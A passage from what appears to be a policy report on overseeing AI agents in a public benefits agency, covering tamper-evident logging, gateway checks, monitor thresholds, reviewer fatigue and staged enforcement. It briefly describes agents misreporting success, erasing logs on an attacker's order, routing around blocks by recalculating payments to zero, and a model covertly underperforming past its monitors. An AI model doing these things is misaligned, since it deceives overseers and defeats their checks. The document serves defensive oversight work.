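Every record also needs an exact time. The result should come from the payment system, since an agent may report that it has done something when the request failed. The list of data the agent accessed is the most useful part here, because it shows that the agent never opened the queue of unprocessed forms. The agency can fix this by giving the agent access to that queue. Without the list, it might have spent weeks rewriting instructions that were not causing the problem.

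Logging often fails where one company's software hands over to another's. When the agent suspends a payment, the model company may record the text its model received and produced, and the contractor may record the tool call. The agency's payment system records which account made the change. Each uses its own reference number, and if several agents share the account, nobody can tell which of them made the change. The agency can solve this by creating a reference number for each task and requiring every supplier to attach it to every record. It should also copy the contractor's records into its own storage as they arrive, because the contractor may delete them before a complaint comes in.

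Agents must not be able to write to their own logs. An agent with that access could erase evidence because an attacker told it to, or delete large log files to free disk space. The cyber agencies' firewall example shows how easily broad permissions allow this. Separate software should write the records through an account the agent cannot access, to storage that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones.

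The agency can make tampering easier to detect by linking the records. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each record's content and the previous record's hash. If someone alters an old record, its hash and all later ones no longer match. An intruder with full control of the storage could recompute every hash, so the agency should send the latest one to internal audit every day. Hashes cannot reveal an action that nobody logged, so the agency also has to compare totals. If the payment system shows 412 suspensions by the agent and the log has 409, three were made through a route that the log does not cover.

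### Where to intercept an action

If the agency also wants to prevent harm, its software has to check actions before they take effect, and where that check is placed determines what it can catch.

The easiest control to add is a standing instruction to the agent, such as "never suspend a claimant who has an unprocessed form". It is also the weakest, because nothing enforces it. A check inside the contractor's software has access to the agent's plan as well as its actions, but the agency then depends on the contractor to maintain it. The agency could instead run its own gateway, a program that receives the exact request for every tool call before it is carried out. A check in the payment system comes last and applies even to requests that bypass the gateway, but it has no information about what the agent read or why it acted.

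For the benefits agency, the gateway is the best place for most checks. The payment system can also enforce a few absolute limits, such as a maximum number of suspensions per hour.

A check that looks at one request at a time cannot detect some harms. Suppose the agent opens the file of a woman who has fled a violent partner and then, in the same task, writes to that partner about his own claim. Both actions are permitted, but his letter might include her new address. The gateway can prevent this only if it keeps a history of each task and applies rules to the whole sequence of requests. For instance, it could hold any letter to one claimant if the agent has opened another claimant's file during the same task.

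An officer's approval should cover only the exact action she saw. If she approves a suspension starting 1 June and the agent then submits one starting 1 May, the gateway should treat the May suspension as a new request.

### Paying for the checks

Storage is cheap, since the agency's 20,000 daily actions fill only about a gigabyte a day at 50 kilobytes each. Checking the actions costs more, particularly when the monitor is an AI model that reads the whole case.

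A two-step monitor reduces the cost by running a cheap check on every action and an expensive one only on the actions the cheap check flags. If the expensive check costs 5 cents per action, running it on all 20,000 actions would cost $1,000 a day. If the cheap check costs a tenth of a cent per action and flags 5% of them, the agency would pay $20 a day for the first step and $50 for the second, or $70 in total.

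Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this design to screen conversations for attempts to get help with weapons. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds about 1% because it passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive check. Part of this reduction comes from a first check that reads signals inside the model as it runs. A deployer that rents its model from another company usually can't read these signals, so its first check has to use fixed rules or a small separate model.

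The drawback is that the expensive check never examines what the cheap one lets through. If each step catches 90% of the harmful actions it examines, the two together catch 81%, or about 16 of the agency's 20 a day. The cheap check should therefore flag too much rather than too little. If it caught 98% by flagging 10% of the traffic, the monitor would catch between 17 and 18 a day, and the daily cost would rise by $50 to $120, which is easily worth it.

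The agency can sample unflagged actions to find what the cheap check misses, but a purely random sample finds rare errors slowly. In the first version, the cheap check misses two harmful actions a day among the 19,000 it does not flag. A random sample of 200 a day would include one of them about once every seven weeks. If both are suspensions, and the agent makes only 400 unflagged suspensions a day, a daily sample of 200 of those would include one harmful suspension on average. The agency should therefore sample heavily from the kinds of action that could do the most harm, and keep a small random sample of everything else in case its assumptions are wrong.

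### Privacy and retention

A complete log can duplicate the agency's case files, including medical letters and bank statements, and expose them to more people. Where possible, the log should hold a reference to each document and its version instead of its text. This works only if the case system keeps old versions. The monitoring team can usually work with case numbers. Anyone who opens a full record should have to give a reason, which the agency also logs.

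Keeping records for longer helps accountability but reduces privacy. If claimants have a year to appeal and the agency deletes its logs after 90 days, it destroys evidence that either side may need. It should keep records of suspensions until the time for appeal has passed and any open case has ended. It could delete records of routine address updates after six months and low-tier records after one month. If there is a complaint or an incident, the agency should stop deleting records of the cases concerned.

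The log also records what staff do. Managers could use the approval times to rank case officers by speed, and officers who know this may approve cases faster and spend less time reading them. The agency should tell staff what it records, and let managers use individual records only to investigate suspected misconduct or a specific error. It can still study approval times for the team as a whole.

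### Contract terms

Many of these records belong to suppliers, so the agency's access depends on its contracts. GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four federal departments and agencies. The sample is not representative, but it shows how weak terms limit a buyer later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract left little room for AI terms, and officials could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. Early contracts for Maven, a military image-analysis programme, lacked requirements clear enough for officials to enforce. Officials told GAO that they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI and would have liked contract terms that others had already vetted. None of the four organisations' AI policies required staff to record lessons from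 their purchases.

GSA's standard clause for buying large language models, the kind of AI that produces text and drives most agents, took effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the supplier must provide "commercially reasonable" means for human oversight, intervention and tracing. If the system works through intermediate steps, the supplier must also provide a summary of the recorded steps, including through an interface that the buyer's software can read. The government may suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

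The clause sets several deadlines for telling the buyer about changes and faults (Legal 500, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause*, 2026; FedScoop).

| Event | Notice to the buyer |
|---|---|
| The contractor adds or replaces a model | 30 days in advance |
| The model company announces that it will withdraw a model | Within 5 business days of its notice |
| A change materially weakens safety limits, increases bias or worsens results | Within 7 calendar days |
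| The contractor learns that it has materially violated the clause | Within 72 hours |
| An incident affects government data in the model | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

Thirty days gives the benefits agency time to rerun its 2,000 test cases on a new model. The seven-day deadline is less useful, because the rent-support agent could take 140,000 actions before the notice arrives. Until then, the agency has to rely on its own monitoring. A contractor can pass on only what it knows, so Legal 500 advises contractors to write matching duties into their agreements with model companies.

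The clause has other gaps. It applies only when the language model is a "material feature" of the purchase, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that it does not apply where the model is incidental to a commercial product. It might therefore not have covered GSA's own unrequested maintenance chatbot. The clause also excludes logs and metadata from its definition of a model's outputs, so a buyer should not assume that it owns them.

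Strict terms may cost a buyer some bidders. A technology trade group told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that parts of the clause could still hamper companies that want to sell to the government. The benefits agency should accept some of that cost for its high-tier systems and settle for less elsewhere. For the rent-support agent, it should take the GSA terms as a minimum and add these:

- The contractor sends a full record of each tool call to the agency's storage as it happens, with the agency's reference number. A summary of steps is not enough to reconstruct a wrongful suspension.
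- The agency owns its copy of the logs and may show it to auditors, courts and claimants.
- The contractor gives notice before it changes the agent's standing instructions or tools, as well as the model.
- New AI features in any software update stay off until the agency turns them on.
- Neither the contractor nor the model company may train models on claimants' data without written permission, which the GSA clause also requires.

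The agency also has to plan for the end of the contract. The GSA clause requires the supplier to help export government data and then delete its own copies, including backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. If the agency has not collected its logs by then, it may lose the only full record of why the agent suspended someone's rent.

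## Setting alarm thresholds and staffing human review

The benefits agency's gateway can hold an action until someone has reviewed it. The agency decides which actions to hold by setting the monitor's alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also sends case officers many more harmless ones, each of which takes time to check.

### From alerts to hours of work

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. Recall is the share of truly harmful actions that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. They give the number of alerts:

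alerts = (harmful actions × recall) + (harmless actions × false alarm rate)

Precision is the share of alerts that concern harmful actions, so it equals the first term divided by the total. Of the agency's 20,000 daily actions, 20 are harmful and 19,980 are harmless. Suppose an officer needs six minutes per alert on average. An obvious mistake takes her a minute or two, but a disputed address can take much longer. The table compares two thresholds.

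| | Setting A (low threshold) | Setting B (high threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful actions flagged per day | 18 | 14 |
| Harmless actions flagged per day | 400 | 40 |
| Total alerts per day | 418 | 54 |
| Precision | 4% | 26% |
| Review time per day | 42 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Harmful actions missed per day | 2 | 6 |

Precision is low at setting A because harmful actions are so rare. Even a small percentage of 19,980 is much larger than 18.

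Buyers can easily misjudge a monitor for this reason. A vendor that tests setting A on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions can truthfully report a precision of 98%, but the same monitor would have a precision of 4% at the agency. Buyers should therefore ask for the recall and the false alarm rate, and calculate the precision from their own share of harmful actions. That share is usually a guess at first. If only 10 of the agency's daily actions were harmful, precision at setting A would be about 2%.

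### Choosing a threshold

Each day, setting A flags four more harmful actions than setting B but takes 36 more hours of review, or about nine hours per additional action flagged. If an officer's time costs $40 an hour, each one costs roughly $360. That is a reasonable price for preventing a wrongful suspension that could make someone lose her home, but too much for catching a letter with the wrong date.

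The agency should therefore use different thresholds for different actions. Suppose 400 of the daily actions are suspensions, including 10 of the 20 harmful actions. With setting A for suspensions and setting B for everything else, the monitor would raise about 63 alerts and flag 16 of the 20 harmful actions. Compared with using setting B for everything, it would flag two more harmful actions, both suspensions, and review would take less than an hour longer, at 6.3 hours. This assumes that the monitor works equally well on every kind of action, which the agency would have to check.

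The agency could also weight each kind of mistake by how bad it is. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, counts a missed action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the agency should still use setting A for suspensions and setting B for everything else. For suspensions, setting A adds only about seven false alarms a day and flags two more harmful actions. For everything else, it would add about 350 false alarms to flag two more. The right threshold depends on how common harm is as well as how bad it is. In Turan's own test, on 125 actions by coding agents, the policy that scored best was to send almost everything to a person. Turan had deliberately chosen difficult actions, and 83 of them needed approval or blocking.

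These calculations assume that officers recognise every harmful action they see. In practice, the number of harmful actions stopped is the number flagged multiplied by the share that officers catch. If officers catch 90% of the harmful actions flagged at setting B, they stop about 12.6 a day. To stop as many at setting A, they would have to catch at least 70% while checking nearly eight times as many alerts.

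Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then tires and becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With that number set at 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 22% when the reviewer saw 72% of them. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe if people tire in this way. Studies of real reviewers would be needed to establish whether they do.

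### Measuring what the monitor misses

The agency can count false alarms because officers see every one, but it has to estimate how many harmful actions never raised an alert.

One way to estimate the monitor's recall is to insert known bad cases and count how many it flags. The agency could take past wrongful suspensions, change the names and dates, and submit them as if the agent had just proposed them. The gateway must discard these requests afterwards so that none reaches the payment system. Twenty cases are too few to tell setting A from setting B, because if the monitor flags 18 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If it flags 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%. At five cases a day, the agency would reach 100 in under three weeks.

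The same cases can test the officers. For example, if the monitor flags 90 inserted cases and officers cancel 72 of them, the officers' catch rate is 80%. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes this rate among the measures of human review, along with the age of the queue and the time reviewers spend on each item. The agency should tell officers that it inserts cases, but not which ones.

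Inserted cases test only for faults that somebody has already thought of. To find others, officers have to check a random sample of unflagged actions. Suppose they check 200 a day for 30 days and find nothing wrong. This takes 600 hours, and the agency can then be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 2,000 unflagged actions are harmful, which could still mean almost ten harmful actions a day. A random sample is therefore better for discovering new kinds of fault than for measuring recall. The agency could sample heavily for a few weeks after launch or a change of model, then cut back to about 20 a day, mostly suspensions.

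Even an experienced developer's monitor can have a large blind spot. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed one kind of covert underperformance by its own model.

All of these estimates depend on what the agency counts as harmful, and reasonable people disagree about that. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Human officers may agree more often, but the agency should still have two officers label each inserted case separately, and a third settle any disagreement, before it uses the case to judge anyone.

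### What doctors do with alerts

Hospitals have long relied on staff to respond to automatic alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, software can warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. At one Saudi hospital in 2020, doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

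A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. In the 23 studies, expert raters judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The most common reasons doctors gave at the Saudi hospital were that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%), which suggests that many of them had read the alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 alerts at another hospital and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The drugs were chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the figure for all alerts was probably higher. The 7.3% is still close to the agency's 4% at setting A, where an officer who made no mistakes would dismiss 96 of every 100 alerts.

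Doctors who get into the habit of dismissing alerts may overlook the true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this problem, but also cites research linking alerts and similar tools to a reduction of up to 81% in medication errors among inpatients. Hospitals therefore have good reason to make the alerts more precise, but would be wrong to switch them off.

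Prescribers responded better to a narrower type of alert, which warned about common anti-inflammatory drugs only when a patient's genes slow the body's breakdown of them. They overrode 37% of 2,361 such alerts, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. The override rate was 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, but about 4% when the patient had not. This suggests that prescribers were considering the patient's history instead of dismissing alerts automatically, although a patient who tolerated a drug once is not necessarily safe taking it again.

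### How well people supervise AI

Coding agents ask for permission before they run many commands, and users approve nearly all of these requests (97% in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, the kind of decline that Turan assumed. The testers stopped six commands that the automated check had allowed, so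 using both would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

A drop to 5% is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic was making a case for its automated check and developers at work may be more careful than the testers, who had no projects of their own at risk. The drop supports having software examine every action and send only a few to people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

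People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 34 participants who approved actions one at a time let through 96 of the 238 actions that overreached the task (40.3%). They each saw an average of seven overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers each saw one. People may find it easier to stay alert when bad actions are more common. Another group wrote their own permission rules beforehand and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules referred back to them. They were asked only about actions their rules had left open, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

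Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety. Still, a plan gives a reviewer something substantial to assess, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans as one alternative to approving each action. At the benefits agency, an officer could review the agent's plan for handling a morning's returned mail. If it proposed to suspend 30 claimants on one street, she would see at once that the problem was probably with the post. She might well miss this if the suspensions reached her one at a time.

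Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a study of 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. One group had no AI, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

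Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The discriminatory AI still affected the results. Participants without AI tended to favour women, but those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but did not reduce nationality bias.

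Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. For the benefits agency, the more worrying result is that biased advice changed decisions even though people often rejected it. An officer may not notice this influence in her own work, so the agency has to compare outcomes across groups of claimants. In follow-up interviews, the professionals put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

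### The argument that human oversight gives false security

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm, point to the human reviewer as the safeguard and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, while the vendor and the officials who chose the system avoid responsibility.

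The second claim has some support. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research suggesting that a human in the loop makes people more willing to use AI but may make the decisions less accurate. The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt rather than reviewing individual cases, but ministers used his report in the way Green describes.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, likewise argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

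Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that overseers do sometimes catch errors, and that critics and defenders first need to agree on what effective oversight is. Their four conditions are that the overseer can change the outcome, understands the situation, has enough self-control to act on her own judgement, and wants to do the job properly. An officer with 418 alerts to clear and no access to the queue of unprocessed forms would fail at least the second condition, so her failure would be evidence against that arrangement rather than against human oversight in general.

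Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, includes accountability and empathy among the aims of oversight. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person who has to answer for the decision. This is a good reason to have an officer handle her appeal, but a weaker defence of mass approval, because an officer who approves a suspension without opening the file offers neither accountability nor empathy.

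Green is right that a rule requiring a human reviewer is not, by itself, evidence that the review works. An agency can get that evidence by inserting known bad cases among those its officers review and reporting to its governing board how many they catch. It can then limit its reliance on human review to what that figure supports.

### When there are too few staff

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the government without the resources. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, but would let them run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk management framework, an analysis of its networks and a buffer zone to protect those networks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop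 is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Staff would also monitor the networks and tools continuously.

Officials from other agencies described different approaches at the same event. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models so that staff can trust their output, and it monitors those models continuously. The National Institutes of Health is building shared infrastructure to apply its policies on data and spending. At the Library of Congress, a separate "AI ops" role handles operations for colleagues who build AI tools. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers how to use AI from their first day.

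These measures make AI easier to manage, but they don't provide the hours needed to review alerts. Rojas is right that agencies don't have the capacity to approve every action, and his safeguards are sensible against an agent that enters the wrong system. They would not stop a wrongful suspension, because the agent is supposed to have the privileges it uses to make one. With two thresholds, the agency can review the agent's riskiest actions in 6.3 hours a day. If it can't spare that time, it should remove the agent's power to make suspensions.

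### What makes review real

To give officers enough time, the agency could limit each of them to 40 alerts a shift, or four hours of review. This limit is a cautious guess based on the decline that Anthropic saw after 50 requests, and the agency should adjust it as results from inserted cases come in. The agency would need two officers on duty with two thresholds and five inserted cases a day, or 11 with setting A for everything. If the agent runs every day of the year and each officer works 220 days, that means about four trained officers in the first arrangement and 18 in the second. The agency also has to plan for busy days, because a claimant whose payment increase is held is short of money while the alert waits in the queue.

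Reviewers also need the right information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues, which people can miss if the interface is poor or they have too little time. The officer's screen should show why the monitor raised the alert, which documents the agent read and what else is in the claimant's file. The agent's own explanation should come last, so that the officer forms her view before reading it.

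Officers need more training than a reminder to be careful. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, but awareness alone may change little. A legal commentary on Mondaq dismisses memos that tell people to "review carefully" as theatre. Officers learn more from finding out which inserted cases they missed, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The agency should also write down when to override the agent, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study lacked such guidance.

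Officers need authority to refuse a suspension, and refusing must not be harder than approving. If an officer can approve a suspension with one click but has to write a paragraph to cancel it, she will tend to approve. The agency should ask for a short reason either way. It should also not give reviewers any target that depends on the number of suspensions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) advises that nobody should oversee output from which they benefit.

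The same paper recommends rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. The 40-alert limit makes this easy because it leaves officers half of each shift for ordinary cases. That gives them a rest from alerts and keeps up the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

The agency should track how often officers approve flagged actions. With two thresholds, about a quarter of alerts concern harmful actions, so officers should cancel about a quarter. If they cancel only a tenth, either the agent has improved or the officers have stopped checking. The agency can use inserted cases to find out which, because attentive officers will still cancel nearly all of them. It should also compare the team's overall approval rates in the first and last hours of a shift to see whether they rise as people tire. If officers start to miss inserted cases, the agency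 should first give each officer fewer alerts. If that doesn't help, it should stop counting their review as a safeguard and restrict what the agent may do.

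## Moving in stages from observation to automatic blocking

When the benefits agency first installs its monitor, nobody knows how often the monitor will be wrong. If it can block actions from the start, it may stop payments that claimants are owed, but if it can only observe, wrongful suspensions will go through. Organisations usually deal with this by introducing the monitor in stages, but they use "stages" to mean two different things.

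### Two ladders

The permission ladder sets out how much the AI agent may do alone. On the bottom rung, the agent drafts a payment suspension and a case officer carries it out. On the top rung, the agent suspends payments itself, and someone may audit the result later.

The enforcement ladder is a series of stages that let the oversight layer act more and more firmly on the agent. In the first stage, observation mode, the monitor records what it would have done but blocks nothing. In the second it alerts staff, in the third it holds risky actions until an officer approves them, and in the last it blocks them without human approval.

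The two are easy to confuse because both can involve human approval. If an officer must sign off every suspension, the agency is limiting the agent, and this works even if the monitor is useless. If the officer sees only the suspensions that the monitor flags, the safeguard works only if the monitor flags the right ones.

An organisation should therefore move its oversight layer to the next stage before it gives an agent new powers. Otherwise, the agent gains those powers while the monitor can still only record what the agent does. One of IMDA's case studies describes oversight coming first at MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those at the higher levels get a technical one. Before it enables the higher levels, the company is adding software that enforces its policies at the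 gateway while agents run.

The permission ladder also has two parts, which IMDA calls action-space (what an agent can do with its tools) and autonomy (its freedom to decide how to reach a goal). The agency should widen one at a time. If it lets the agent recalculate payments and drops the fixed procedure in the same week, it won't know which change caused a new fault.

Joint guidance from the six cyber security agencies, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, also advises organisations to increase an agent's access and independence gradually, beginning with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. Organisations should evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to expand its scope and when to withdraw access. Designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. The agencies give no figure for how much evidence justifies the next step, so each organisation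 has to choose its own.

### Starting with a small share of the work

GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital services for the government, introduced AI coding agents in stages. According to IMDA, it began with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech staff could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems that held less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

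GovTech used this period to build central logging and monitoring, and a way for developers to reach approved MCP tools from an isolated environment. Its testers checked these guardrails by attacking them. The second phase, which was beginning in May 2026, gives the agents to developers in other government bodies and later to contractors. GovTech is adding outside tools one at a time, starting with the design program Figma.

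The first phase also showed GovTech which controls were too awkward. Developers got too many approval requests, so GovTech let them run some commands in a sandbox without approval. It also dropped a requirement for complicated local set-ups. A small group of trained users can report such problems before thousands of people start looking for ways around the controls.

IMDA describes what GovTech learned but gives no numerical test for moving to the second phase. Its other case studies don't give one either. Stability Solutions, which builds record-keeping systems on blockchains, has employees check every message from outsiders before it reaches the company's public-facing agent. The company expects to drop this check as the agent improves, but the case study doesn't specify how much improvement would be enough. Singapore's government was also still running trials and reviewing its frameworks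 for agents in October 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

The benefits agency could begin with one local office that handles 5% of its cases. The agent would take 1,000 actions a day there, including 20 suspensions and about one action that the agency ought to stop. Officers could decide whether to approve each suspension, which would take two hours a day at six minutes each. This would protect those claimants while the monitor runs in observation mode.

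### Four stages of enforcement

The table gives criteria that the agency could use for suspensions. The numbers are starting points, and the agency should write down its own before it begins, because managers who are impatient to finish can easily relax unwritten criteria.

| | Observation mode | Alerts to staff | Holding for approval | Automatic blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter when | The log matches the payment system's totals | Officers are on duty and every type of alert has a set response | The gateway can hold an action, and every type of hold has a time limit | One rule has passed its test and an officer can reverse any block |
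| Measure | Recall on inserted cases, false alarm rate, alerts per day | Time from alert to decision, officers' catch rate | Waiting time, share of held actions that officers cancel | Wrong blocks in a daily sample, complaints, the agent's repeated attempts |
| Typical failure | Nobody reads the results | The alert arrives after the harm | Officers approve without reading | Nobody notices the wrong blocks |
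| Move on when | The monitor flags 85 of 100 inserted wrongful suspensions, and officers can handle the volume | Officers answer 95% of alerts within an hour and cancel 80% of inserted cases | Officers have cancelled 300 independent held actions in a row under one rule | This is the last stage, but sampling continues |
| Go back when | Records are missing | Alerts wait more than a day | Officers cancel fewer than 80% of inserted cases | A block seriously harms someone, or the law or the model changes |

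**Observation mode.** Officers in the pilot office already decide every suspension. If they decide before seeing the monitor's verdict, the agency can compare their decisions with the monitor's verdicts and learn how often each was wrong. The observation period should include at least one month-end payment run and, if possible, a change in benefit rates, since a monitor that works on quiet days may fail on busy ones.

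Observation cannot show how the agent will behave once its actions are blocked. An agent blocked from suspending a payment may look for another way to finish its task, such as recalculating the payment to zero. The agency should test for such workarounds with invented cases before it turns on any block, and watch for them afterwards.

**Alerts to staff.** At this stage the action goes ahead and the system immediately alerts an officer. This works when there is time to undo the action. For example, if the agency prints its letters at 6 p.m., an alert at 2 p.m. leaves four hours to withdraw a bad one. Alerts work badly for emails, which a claimant may read within a minute, so the agency should skip this stage for emails that could do harm.

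**Holding for approval.** It is difficult to decide what should happen to a held action when no officer is available. IMDA advises denying actions by default when the approval process fails. That is right for a suspension, because the claimant keeps receiving money. But denying an increase in someone's payment leaves that person short. The agency could release small increases after 24 hours and check them later, while holding suspensions until an officer reviews them.

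Individual rules are ready for automatic blocking long before the monitor as a whole is. At its low threshold, the monitor would flag about 17 suspensions a day across the agency, of which about eight would be proper. If it blocked all 17 automatically, nearly half the blocks would be mistakes. A fixed rule such as "no suspension where the claimant has an unprocessed form" should be wrong much less often, and the agency can automate that rule while officers continue to review everything else.

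*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six automatic responses besides allowing or blocking an action: pausing the agent, escalating to a person, narrowing what the agent may do, modifying the request, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling back an action that has already happened. For the claimant with the unprocessed form, deferring is better than blocking, because the gateway could wait until staff have processed the form and then have the agent look at the case again. Tallam's test software made each decision in millionths of a second, so speed is not a reason to avoid these responses, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design on a working agent.

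When automatic blocks go wrong, the agency should return to holding actions for approval rather than letting them through, which would replace one kind of harm with another. If the officers can't review the held actions fast enough, the agency should move the agent down the permission ladder. The cyber agencies similarly recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

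### How much evidence is enough

If officers review n actions and find no serious failure, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. A simple calculation gives a plausible upper limit on that rate.

If a share p of actions are serious failures and the cases are independent, the chance that n reviewed actions are all clean is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n and n is large, this chance is about 5%, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^−3, or 0.0498. A higher failure rate makes a clean run even less likely. After n clean reviews, the agency can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

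| Clean reviews in a row | Failure rate is probably below | Review time at 6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 7 | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 hours |

The rule applies to both ladders, but a failure is a harmful action by the agent on the permission ladder and a wrong block on the enforcement ladder. If a blocking rule held 300 actions and officers rightly cancelled all 300, we can infer that fewer than about 1% of its automatic blocks would be mistakes.

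The agency's agent would soon fail a review of its suspensions. Ten of its 400 daily suspensions are harmful, so officers reviewing them at random would find a harmful one after about 40 reviews on average. The agent might do better with address updates. If one in 20,000 updates is harmful, it has an 86% chance of getting through 3,000 reviews without a failure. If it does, the agency could reasonably let it make address updates without prior approval.

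An agent has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, one third of the 1 in 1,000 rate the agency wants to show, would still fail the test 63% of the time. The agency can plan for this by choosing a longer test of about 4,750 reviews that allows one failure. It must choose before the test starts, because if the agency begins again after each failure, a poor agent will eventually pass by luck.

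*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes a test with this weakness for AI agents that write software in banks and other regulated firms. A firm may loosen its oversight of a type of task after at least 20 clean deployments in a row. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 7 after 20 clean deployments. An agent that fails one time in ten would produce such a run after about 72 deployments on average. Kang adds other conditions, including that reviewers reject fewer than 5% of the agent's proposals and that compliance staff agree. These conditions would probably catch such an agent if reviewers noticed its failures, but requiring 20 clean deployments adds little to them.

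Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the test. If officers recognise only 80% of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and the agency needs 3,750 clean reviews instead of 3,000. It can make this correction using the catch rate it already measures with inserted cases.

### When cases are alike

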